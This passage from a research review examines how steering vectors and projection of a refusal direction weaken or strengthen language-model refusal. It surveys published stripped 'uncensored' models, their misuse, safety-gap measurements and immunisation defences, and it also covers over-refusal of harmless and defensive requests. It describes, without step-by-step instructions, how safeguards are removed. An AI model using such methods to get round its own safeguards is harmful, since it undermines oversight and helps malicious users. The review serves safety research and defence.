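| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer | 97% | 96% | 95% |
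| Gemma-2-9B, none | 25% | 82% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B, fixed refusal vector | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlphaSteer | 98% | 79% | 79% |

*Results from Sheng and colleagues, averaged over seven kinds of jailbreak.*

AlphaSteer gives most of the fixed vector's protection with almost none of its side effects. The comparison somewhat overstates AlphaSteer's advantage, because the fixed vector was strong enough to ruin arithmetic in two of the models, and a weaker one would have done less damage. AlphaSteer also did much better than an earlier method that steers only when an activation resembles those of harmful prompts. That method solved none of the maths problems on any of the three models, apparently because it treated them as harmful requests.

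The guarantee covers only harmless requests that resemble the ones used to compute the matrix. A new kind of harmless request could produce activations in the directions the method treats as empty, and the model might then refuse it. Sheng and colleagues didn't test larger models or models that reason before answering. They acknowledge that someone could fit the same regression to the reversed refusal vector.

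### When steering weakens refusal by accident

All of these methods are meant to change refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how steering towards other traits affects refusal. They built ordinary contrastive vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates.

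Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The biggest changes occurred with a jailbreak template, where steering often raised the rate by more than 30 points. On plain harmful requests, it typically moved the rate by less than 15. The larger Qwen models were harder to jailbreak before steering, but steering changed their attack success rates more than those of the smaller ones.

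As one might expect, a vector for sycophancy or openness generally made the models more compliant, including with harmful requests. Other effects were harder to guess from the vector's label. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems made the models safer, as did one for opposing LGBTQ rights, though the latter also made them refuse many more harmless requests. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect on attack success. Scores on two general knowledge tests usually changed by less than five points, so a developer who checked only those scores would probably have missed the changes in safety.

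Jailbreaks expose the same weakness in steering meant to reduce over-refusal. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They wanted the models to answer more requests that only look harmful, while still refusing those that are. For four of the methods, the positive half of the contrast set included refusals of harmful requests, so that the vector wouldn't push against them. The fifth method sets its direction at right angles to the direction for genuine refusal.

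This mostly worked on plain requests. The models answered more look-alikes, and their safety score on harmful requests, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by between −0.10 and +0.05. With jailbreaks added to the same requests, the score fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, it dropped from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36. The fifth method lowered that model's score by 0.25, which was no better than the rest.

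A steered model can evidently keep refusing plain harmful requests but lack the safety margin to resist a jailbreak. Anyone who steers a model, for any purpose, therefore needs to test it with both.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A vector for some other trait can point partly along the refusal direction or partly against it, so adding the vector also makes the model more or less likely to refuse.

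Suppose a formality vector has length 5 and a cosine of −0.3 with the refusal direction. Its component along the refusal direction is its length times the cosine, 5 × (−0.3) = −1.5. Adding the vector once to change formality therefore also moves the activation 1.5 units away from refusal, which nobody intended. As before, subtracting the vector has the opposite effect, moving the activation 1.5 units towards refusal.

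The obvious fix is to delete that part before using the vector. By Pythagoras, the remaining vector has length √(5² − 1.5²) ≈ 4.77, about 95% of the original. It is at right angles to the refusal direction, so it should still make the model formal without affecting refusal.

The first half of this account fits the data well. Li and colleagues compared each vector's cosine with how steeply attack success changed as they increased the coefficient. With one of the jailbreak templates, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. The smallest model didn't show this relationship with that template, but did with the other template and on plain requests. As the account predicts, attack success rose with vectors that pointed against refusal and fell with those that pointed along it.

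### What overlap leaves unexplained

Li and colleagues deleted the overlapping part from every vector and repeated the tests, but the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. For one template in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

A steering vector's cosine with the main refusal direction predicts its effect on refusal well, yet removing that direction from the vector changes the effect little. One likely reason is that refusal has more than one direction, so the vector can still affect refusal through the others. A vector that points against the main direction may tend to point against the others too, in which case the cosine reflects the overlap with all of them, but the deletion removes only one. Another likely reason is that later layers can turn what is left of the vector back into something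 that affects refusal.

Overlap alone cannot explain some of the evidence. If a vector weakens refusal by pointing against it, subtracting the vector should strengthen refusal. But when Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on Llama-3.1-8B, strong steering in either direction raised attack success for most kinds of jailbreak. For one kind, attack success rose by 30 percentage points with the largest positive coefficient and by 24 with the largest negative one. The earlier audit would have missed much of this because it summarised each vector by the difference between its effects at the two ends of the range, so equal harm in both directions cancels out. The same happens in Tan and colleagues' straight-line fits.

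Results with random vectors support the same conclusion. Bodin and colleagues found that even these vectors sometimes removed refusal in models with 8 billion weights. Activations in models of that size have 4,096 coordinates, and two random directions with that many coordinates typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A random vector of length 5 would therefore move refusal by less than 0.1, compared with 1.5 in the formality example.

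One possible explanation is that any strong steering disturbs the opening of the reply. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues in which harmless steering vectors made the stock opening words of a refusal less likely. If a model usually refuses by starting with a particular phrase, steering in almost any direction could make that phrase less likely, and a reply that starts differently may go on to comply. This would explain why steering in either direction can do harm, but not why some vectors make models safer.

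### Cleaning a vector

Li and Kasneci also deleted a direction, but used an algorithm to find it. The algorithm looks for a direction whose removal makes the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered model does. Removing it must also keep the steered behaviour close to the original and avoid new refusals of harmless requests. Whenever a candidate breaks one of these two limits, the algorithm gives that limit more weight in the next round.

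| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction deleted from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction deleted from the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

*Attack success rate from Li and Kasneci, averaged over three traits and seven kinds of test prompt.*

Deleting the standard refusal direction undid 13% of the damage in the smaller Qwen model, 45% in the larger one and 15% in the Llama model. Deleting the learned direction undid nearly all of it in the Llama model and made the Qwen models safer than they were without steering. Three of the seven kinds of test prompt were jailbreaks that the algorithm hadn't seen, and the improvement carried over to them.

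The cleaned vectors' intended effect averaged 88% of the original in the larger Qwen model and slightly more than the original in the other two models. False refusals rose by at most about four percentage points. Both limits were necessary. In a test with the corrigibility vector on the Llama model, the false refusal rate was 13 points higher than the unsteered model's without the limit on false refusals, and 50 points higher without either limit.

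"Cleaning" is a slightly misleading word for this, because deleting a freely chosen direction from a vector can also add something. For example, if the second coordinate stands for refusal, a formality vector of (2, 0) has no refusal component. Its part along the direction (0.5, −0.87) is (0.5, −0.87), and deleting that leaves (1.5, 0.87), a slightly weaker formality vector that also pushes towards refusal. This may partly explain why the cleaned vectors made the Qwen models safer than before. It can't be the whole explanation, because those vectors lowered average attack success with negative coefficients as well as positive ones, and a fixed push towards refusal would raise attack success when the coefficient is negative.

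Aravindan and colleagues adjust the original vector without deleting anything from it or changing its length. They aim to make the activations in a later layer match, as nearly as possible, those of the model steered with the original vector on ordinary prompts and those of the unsteered model on harmful prompts. The adjustment takes minutes, and they used 32 prompts of each kind.

In one test, a corrigibility vector raised a Qwen model's attack success rate from 28.7% to 45.0%. The adjusted vector brought the rate back to around the unsteered level while keeping the gain in corrigibility. Deleting the refusal direction had left the Qwen model less safe than before steering and had reduced the intended effect in a Llama model. However, these tests used only plain harmful requests, which are the least likely to reveal a loss of safety.

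The same procedure can make a refusal vector more selective, by matching the steered model's behaviour on harmful prompts and the unsteered model's on harmless ones, but in these tests much of the safety gain was lost. In the Qwen model, the original refusal vector cut attack success from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that the model answered in full from 56% to 38%. With the adjusted vector, that share rose to 61%, but attack success was 27.5%, so the model kept about a quarter of the safety gain. The Llama model kept half of the gain, and its share of full answers rose from 39% to 41%, compared with 44% without steering.

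Both methods must be run again for each new vector, and both assume that the wanted effect can be separated from the unwanted one. Aravindan and colleagues give an example where it can't. A vector that makes a model answer in another language should also make it refuse in that language. But the unsteered model refuses in English, so matching that model's behaviour on harmful prompts pulls the vector back towards English.

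## How much misuse has followed from removing safety behaviour?

People also deliberately remove refusal from models and publish them, and nobody knows how much harm has followed. Most of the evidence is counts of stripped models, meaning models whose safety behaviour someone has deliberately removed. There are also signs that criminals use such models, and laboratory measurements of what the models can do.

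### A census of stripped models

The most detailed count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, September 2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs. The team searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. A language model sorted the resulting 17,727 repositories, or project pages, and rejected 30% as false matches. The rest dated from January 2024 to early March 2026 and included 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 blends of stripped models with other models, and 178 datasets for harmful training.

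A similar search of GitHub, where programmers share code, found 1,643 applications that run on a stripped model or recommend one. The classifier marked 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the safeguards being absent. It marked the rest as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of the applications and cybersecurity tools 16%, and nine applications were dedicated malware generators.

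The classifier was run on the data once, and nobody checked a sample of its decisions, so its error rate is unknown. The census also covers only public pages on two sites, so it misses anything people share privately or elsewhere.

Production of stripped models grew quickly towards the end of the period. Until late 2025, a producer had to either fine-tune a model or understand its internals well enough to find and delete a refusal direction. In November 2025 a free program automated the second method. Producers made about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before that, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The later models make up about 44% of all the originals in the census. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

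The program probably doesn't account for the whole increase. It made about 54% of the new originals in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month from other sources, well above the earlier 89 a month. The program may have made some of those too, since 21% of the originals have no information about how they were made.

The number of new applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the rise began months before the program appeared. Garcia and colleagues link it to a second model-sharing site that made stripped models much easier to install. The timing fits, and the instructions for 43% of the applications mention that site, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. If this explanation is right, how easily people can run a stripped model matters more than how many exist.

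### Why copies outlast a takedown

Many stripped models are too large for a home computer when uncompressed. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Volunteers compress the models by reducing the number of bits per weight, then upload the smaller versions to their own accounts. Stripped models had an average of 2.4 such copies each, and one producer's 192 models had about 1,800 in total.

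If Hugging Face deletes an original, copies remain on other people's accounts and on other sites, and anyone who has downloaded one can upload it again. One account that had published 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but Garcia and colleagues report that the models continue to circulate. Similarly, in 2025, users uploaded more than 5,000 image models that imitate real people to Hugging Face after another site banned them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

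Takedowns might achieve more if they targeted the people who make the copies, because three accounts published 52% of the copies, whereas 61% of producers published only one original each. But compressing a model is largely automatic and requires no knowledge of how to remove refusal, so other volunteers could presumably take over. Removing an account also doesn't affect files that people have already downloaded.

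It isn't clear which models Hugging Face wants to remove. Its policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals may not have been designed for either. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models there in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. In October the company took down a model that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations, but left similar models up. It didn't answer his questions about the difference.

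### What the census cannot show

The census has no data on how many people use the 1,643 applications, what those people ask for, or whether the answers help them do harm. The applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars between them, or roughly seven each. Stars are like likes on social media, and most users never give one, so they understate use, but the low average suggests that many of these projects have a small audience.

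The census also does not give an overall split between contrastive methods and ordinary fine-tuning, but an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), provides limited evidence. The researchers started with models and datasets described as uncensored, then trained a classifier to identify other uncensored models, mainly from their ancestry. By July 2025 they had identified 11,598 uncensored models. They attributed 548 to projection and 1,620 to training or fine-tuning, while nearly all the rest were compressed copies or blends. Projection therefore accounted for about a quarter of the models made by either method.

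The program behind 54% of new originals in early 2026 also uses projection, so the contrastive share has probably grown since the 2025 study. But the two studies sort models differently, and the 2025 list includes some base models that were never trained to refuse. One of these is the most downloaded model on the list, with nearly 20 million downloads, so the study's download totals are a poor measure of demand for models with their safety behaviour removed.

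Stripping also leaves some refusals in place. Lin and colleagues tested a sample of 12 models made by projection and found that they answered 68% of harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 13% for the models they were made from.

### Evidence of criminal use

The two studies disagree about how many applications are malicious.

| | 2025 study | 2026 census |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | July 2025 | March 2026 |
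| Models, including copies and blends | 11,598 | 12,182 |
| Share that are compressed copies | 75% | 67% |
| GitHub applications | 229 | 1,643 |
| Applications classed as malicious | 14 (6%) | 411 (25%) |
| Who classified the applications | Two security professionals | A language model |

*Counts from Lin and colleagues and Garcia and colleagues.*

Malicious applications may have become more common in the eight months between the studies, but different definitions could also explain the gap. Lin and colleagues classed erotic role-play and storytelling as malicious services. All 14 of their malicious GitHub applications fall into those two groups, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler. They also found 52 commercial or public websites running on models with their safety behaviour removed. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Someone who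 doesn't count erotic writing between adults as misuse would reach a much lower total.

Some of that material is indefensible. One role-play service with over 14,000 active users had reportedly offered scenarios involving the sexual abuse of children. The service had begun to remove them, but users were finding ways around its rules.

Lin and colleagues also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that concerned stripped models. Twenty of these advertised applications, and in the other twelve, experienced users taught newcomers how to set up their own instead of paying for a commercial service. These listings are few, but they show that some criminals know about these models and want them.

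More recent evidence is similar. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company Sophos found an AI service without safeguards for sale by subscription on a hacking forum. The service can generate malware, and its seller presented it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The advertisement shows that the seller expects customers, but not that anyone has used the service in an attack.

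The best-documented harm involves images. In the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. People have therefore altered open-weight models to do serious harm, but this evidence doesn't involve refusal in chat models or connect the harm to contrastive steering.

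### The safety gap

Another approach is to measure how much a model could help a criminal, without waiting for a crime. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in the counter-terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and the outcome within that limit depends on how willing the model is to cooperate.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, turned this idea into a number. Let a be the model's accuracy on questions about a dangerous subject, and c the share of dangerous requests that it answers. They multiply the two to estimate the model's effective dangerous capability, ac. The safety gap is the difference between this product after someone removes the safeguards and before. If removal leaves accuracy unchanged, the gap is

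G = a(c₁ − c₀)

where c₀ is the share of requests answered before removal and c₁ the share answered after it.

Suppose a developer trains two models to refuse requests for formal letters. Each model writes a letter for 5% of requests, or 95% once someone has removed the refusals. The weaker model gets half of its letters right, and the stronger one 80%. With refusals in place, the weaker model writes a correct letter for 2.5% of requests and the stronger one for 4%, so both would look safe if formal letters were harmful. Without refusals, the rates are 47.5% and 76%. Removing refusals therefore adds 45 percentage points for the weaker model and 72 for the stronger one, although both had learned to refuse equally well.

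Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge relevant to weapons rose from about 55% in the smallest model to 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly affected it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while those without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The product of accuracy and compliance rate stayed below 0.05 in all but one of the original models, but it increased with size in the models without safeguards. A developer who tested only the original models would have missed nearly all of that increase.

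They removed safeguards by fine-tuning and by projection. Fine-tuning typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, whereas projection hardly changed them. They didn't apply projection to the largest model, but it seems to have preserved more of the other models' general usefulness than fine-tuning did.

The measure is crude. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and an accuracy of 55% overstates what the smallest model knows. The test questions are also individually harmless, because publishing dangerous questions with correct answers would itself be risky. A model can pass such a test and still be unable to guide someone through a real project. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it widened with model size in both model families tested.

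*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that evaluators assess the worst case for an open-weight model by measuring the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. But lack of skill protects less now that anyone can download a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed.

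### The newest measurements

A model can have a small safety gap and still be unsafe. If it already answers every dangerous request, c₁ and c₀ are equal and the gap is zero. Some leading open-weight models seem close to this. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. GLM-5.2's capabilities were only a few months behind those of the best hosted models.

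The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the same lag in more detail. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), it tested models on 70 hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers them weaker evidence than the hacking tasks because it had fewer of them. Safeguards barely interfered with the testing. Another open-weight model, from DeepSeek, occasionally refused a task, but the testers only had to ask again.

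AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best hosted models to fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. The lag is getting shorter as models become more capable. In April 2026, two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

An open-weight model with skills comparable to Mythos Preview's arrived within months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at Anthropic and found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete attacks on software without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and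 100% of the time, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells hosted models that compete with Zhipu's. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reached a similar view of the model's abilities twelve days earlier, rating it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Stokel-Walker reports that in another set of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its restrictions. If the two sets of tests were comparable, removing the restrictions would add at most 36 percentage points to the compliance rate that simple techniques already achieve. For this model, editing the weights may matter less than releasing it with weak safeguards.

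Other open-weight models start with stronger refusals, but these don't seem to survive a determined effort to remove them either. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* described an experiment with the research group FAR.AI on 21 of the most popular open-weight models. The researchers could defeat the safeguards of all 21. The CTC Sentinel article's pilot test of terrorism-related requests found almost no safeguards left in models that other people had already modified to remove them.

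The attacks that these measurements give reason to fear have not come to light so far. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites. Lambert considers this a reason to doubt calls for a ban on open-weight models. In February, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) noted that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety, since nobody was tracking such models systematically.

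The lack of known attacks is some evidence that stripped models have not made large attacks easy, since these models have been available for years and some attacks would probably have come to light. But most of these models were much less capable than GLM-5.3, and a month is a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and have investigators trace it to a particular model. Tracing is also hard because a model running on a criminal's own computer sends no records to anyone else. The lack of known attacks is therefore stronger evidence against frequent, obvious disasters than against a steady amount of fraud and malware that these models made slightly easier to produce.

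### Who else wants the refusals gone

Many people who remove refusals have no criminal purpose. Security staff have to read malicious code and reconstruct attacks, and their requests can look just like an attacker's. Hugging Face's staff had this problem in July 2026, after AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into the company's systems. According to ThreatDown, a security vendor, the staff asked a leading commercial model to analyse records of the attack, but its safeguards blocked the request. They switched to an open-weight model on their own computers, which also kept the sensitive records inside the company.

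Defenders could get the same help from a hosted model if its provider had a good way to verify who they were. But researchers who measure the safety gap would still have to remove the safeguards, because they compare the model with and without them. Fasano and colleagues, among GLM-5.3's sharpest critics, also accept that its abilities can help people secure their systems.

Other users object to the restrictions themselves. The developer of one program for removing refusals calls the restrictions "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that removing them only turns a model into "an answering machine".

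The word "censorship" is easier to defend when the forbidden subject is political. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) tested three models trained to reason using the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, on 513 harmful requests and 1,455 questions likely to displease the Chinese Communist Party. The largest model gave a stock refusal to 44% of the political questions and 26% of the harmful requests. The smallest did so for 25% and 7%, respectively. Many of the refused questions concerned historical events or criticism of political leaders.

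The researchers conclude that the developer seems to have put political sensitivity ahead of safety. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because some of the political questions came from a collection built from questions that a related Chinese model had refused. Any model in that family would probably refuse an unusually large share of them. Even so, these models clearly had political restrictions as well as safety ones.

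The models also avoided political subjects in a second way. The medium-sized model skipped its usual written reasoning for 75% of the political questions but only 5% of the harmful requests. Cyberey and Evans computed a steering vector for this behaviour, and subtracting it made the model write out its reasoning again. The model then explained why the Tiananmen Square protests are a forbidden topic in China, so the information was already in the model.

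Because the habit was much more common with political questions, a vector aimed at it might remove political restrictions while leaving most safety refusals in place. In ordinary chat models, the two kinds of refusal seem harder to separate. When Cyberey and Evans also subtracted a refusal vector in eight of those models, the average probability of refusing one set of harmful requests fell from between 66% and 97%, depending on the model, to 16% or less. Because such a vector doesn't target political refusals alone, a dissident who uses it to discuss a banned subject is likely to end up with a model that is also more likely to write phishing emails.

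Cyberey and Evans acknowledge that both a dissident and a criminal could use their method, and argue that whether a restriction counts as safety or censorship depends on the values of the person judging it. Their second claim is plausible for political speech and erotica, where laws and customs differ widely between countries, but much less so for instructions for making a biological weapon, which almost no one defends as free expression.

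The people who developed the methods are also divided. Arditi, first author of the 2024 paper on the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about models stripped of their safety behaviour.

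## Can a method add safety without also being able to remove it?

Anyone who can strengthen refusal with a contrast can usually weaken it with the same one. Domenic Rosati, a doctoral student at Dalhousie University, named this problem in *Control Symmetry*, a forum post recruiting volunteers for a 2024 AI Safety Camp project. Control symmetry is the degree to which a method for moving a model towards one goal works equally well for moving it towards the opposite goal. It is broader than sign symmetry because it doesn't require a coefficient. Fine-tuning, for example, has no sign to reverse, but it has control symmetry because people can use it to train a model on either refusals or compliant answers.

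Rosati wanted methods that could help make models safer but not less safe. In the project's proposal, *Asymmetric control in LLMs*, he admitted that he wasn't convinced such methods could exist. He thought a negative result would still be useful because it would give researchers reason to be much more careful about developing steering.

### The power-seeking example

Rosati's main example came from *Representation Engineering*, which steered two Llama 2 chat models towards and away from power-seeking and immoral behaviour, then had each version play 30 games that score both tendencies.

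| Model and steering | Power-seeking | Immorality | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, towards | 108.0 | 110.0 | 16.8 |
| 7 billion weights, none | 106.2 | 100.2 | 19.5 |
| 7 billion weights, away | 100.0 | 93.5 | 19.4 |
| 13 billion weights, towards | 105.5 | 97.6 | 17.6 |
| 13 billion weights, none | 105.4 | 96.6 | 17.7 |
| 13 billion weights, away | 99.9 | 92.4 | 18.8 |

*Average scores from Representation Engineering.*

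Every score moved in the intended direction, but most of the increases were small. Steering against power-seeking lowered it by 6.2 points in the smaller model and 5.5 in the larger one, while steering toward it raised it by only 1.8 and 0.1. Immorality rose by 9.8 points in the smaller model but by only 1.0 in the larger one. With only 30 games, changes that small may be noise. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence of control symmetry for immorality in the smaller model, but hardly any evidence of it in the larger one.

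### Is factual accuracy a one-way case?

Rosati suggested that factual accuracy might be an exception. True statements are consistent with each other because they describe the same world. A method that pushes a model towards falsehood should produce more and more contradictions, until the model becomes worse at everything. Pushing it towards the truth does not cause this problem. He gave retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, as an example of a one-way method.

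His own proposal contains evidence against this. Model editing is a family of methods for changing particular facts in a model's weights, and its main benchmark measures how well an edit makes the model output a false statement. Such edits evidently work, at least for one fact at a time.

The two observations are compatible if falsehoods become harder to sustain as their number grows. Editing a model to say that the town library opens at ten instead of nine conflicts with very little else it has learned, whereas a model that gave the wrong hours for every library, shop and school would constantly contradict itself. But a person spreading misinformation may need only one false claim, and the asymmetry offers little protection against that. Retrieval can also be used to make a model less accurate, since whoever chooses the documents can choose false ones.

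### The reply from orthogonality

One commenter on the post doubted that one-way control could exist. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If so, the commenter argued, a method that can make a model nice to humans can probably also make it nice to man-eating tigers. At best, we could hope for methods that work slightly better in one direction. These might exist because most people whose writing a model learns from are fairly decent, which could make decent behaviour easier to produce than its opposite.

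A method that takes its goal as an input can be used to remove safety as well as add it. In preference training, swapping the preferred and rejected replies reverses what the model learns, just as swapping the halves of a contrast set reverses a steering vector. A developer could add a check on the content of the examples, but anyone running the code could delete the check.

However, the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a change can be possible in both directions but much harder in one. The thesis also doesn't cover knowledge. Someone can delete a fact from a model without having a copy of it, but needs a copy to put it back. So even when a method is symmetric, the model it is applied to, or who has access to that model, can make one direction harder than the other.

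### From one-way methods to resistant models

The project set out to find a method with asymmetric control. Its goal then became a model that people could still adapt for harmless purposes but not train for harmful ones. Rosati, Wehner and Atanasov call such a model immunised, and they explained the change in a June 2024 post with the same title as the project's paper, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024).

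An immunised model must meet three conditions, and ideally a fourth. The main one is resistance. Let f(t) be a score for how harmful the model is after t steps of harmful training, and let φ be the highest score the developer will accept. Strong resistance means that f(t) ≤ φ for every t. Weak resistance means that this holds for at least the first T steps, where T should be more steps than an attacker has the budget to run. The model must also perform as well as before on harmless tasks (stability) and resist training on harmful examples that the developer never saw (generalisation). Ideally, it should still learn harmless tasks at the normal speed (trainability).

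Suppose a developer wants a model to stay informal and will accept at most 10% formal replies. An ordinary model passes 10% after 50 steps of training on formal letters, while the immunised one takes 5,000, a delay that counts as weak resistance. The resistance generalises if the model also resists training on formal emails, and the model is still trainable if it learns French as quickly as before. Trainability is optional, but without it, people with harmless aims would have a reason to break the defence.

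The three researchers left attacks by steering out of scope, though the project had begun with steering. They conceded that a defence against fine-tuning is useless if people can still remove refusal by steering, and vice versa.

Immunisation isn't a one-way method in the sense of the original post, because the developer decides what counts as harmful. A government could presumably use the same procedure to make political censorship hard to train away. Only the finished model is one-way, and it would preserve its developer's mistakes along with the safeguards. Rosati anticipated a version of this worry in his proposal, that a model which resists control seems dangerous even if it resists in a good direction. He answered that the project's goal was to find only methods that couldn't block beneficial changes, but this assumes the search for one-way control succeeds.

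*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence meant to meet the four conditions. Before releasing a model, the developer trains it to keep performing well on harmless text, to make harmful answers less likely, and to turn its activations for harmful text into something close to random noise. The noise should leave less for later fine-tuning to recover. Ordinary safety training leaves those activations largely intact, so a little fine-tuning can put them back to use.

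Llama 2 Chat had a harmfulness score of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Six versions of harmful fine-tuning raised it to between 0.47 and 0.74 without the defence, and to between 0.08 and 0.13 with it. Giving the model extra refusal training instead didn't help. The defended model's scores on general tests moved by at most 0.02, and it learned five harmless tasks as well as the original did. It also resisted kinds of harm held back from the defence, as long as the examples came from the same collection. Stronger harmful fine-tuning or a different collection of harmful questions could break the defence.

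### A limit on slowing down training

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later tested Representation Noising and other defences at different fine-tuning speeds. Ordinary fine-tuning eventually overcame all the earlier defences.

They then tried to make training itself impractical. Suppose a model has one weight, x, and its error is (c/2)x², where c sets how sharply the error curves. Each training step multiplies x by 1 − ηc, where η is the step size. This brings x closer to its best value, 0, only if η is less than 2/c. With c = 1, a step size of 0.5 halves x each step. With c = 1,000,000, the step size must be below 0.000002, which may be too small to change a real model's behaviour. Larger steps make the error grow, which ruins the model.

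Their method raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. In their tests, scores on general benchmarks moved by about one point at most, and at high enough curvature, fine-tuning ruined the model before it could restore the unwanted knowledge. But the method slows all training, including harmless training. They also proved that someone who understands the defence can restore normal training by making the model larger, and that the computation this takes grows only in proportion to the model's size. Under their assumptions, the proof covers every defence that slows training in this way. They therefore see the approach mainly as protection against accidental misuse. Slower training also doesn't prevent steering, because steering involves no training.

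### Spreading refusal over more directions

Projection removes refusal so effectively because refusals that come from safety training mostly depend on a single direction, although other kinds of refusal use several. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a version of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion weights, and traced this reliance on one direction partly to stock phrases.

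During training, each example pushes the model's final activation towards the vector for the reply's intended first word. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes towards the same vector, and the changes accumulate along one line. Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank, which is the total squared strength of the changes in all directions divided by the squared strength in the strongest direction. A stable rank of 1 means that all the changes lie along one line.

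For the opening words themselves, the formula is simple:

stable rank = 1 / (share of replies that use the most common opening)

Suppose a developer trains a model to write formally using 100 example replies. If all of them begin with "Certainly", the stable rank is 1. If 50 begin with "Certainly", 25 with "Indeed" and 25 with "Naturally", it is 1/0.5 = 2. Ten equally common openings would give 10. Backpropagation through the remaining layers changes these numbers. In OLMo's activations for harmful requests, the stable rank was only about 1 to 3.

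Labunets first tested the idea without changing the model. He chose groups of 80 harmful prompts so that the refusals in each group began with between 1 and 16 different openings. The groups with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and deleting their refusal direction reduced refusal slightly less. But the prompts in these groups may also have differed in other ways.

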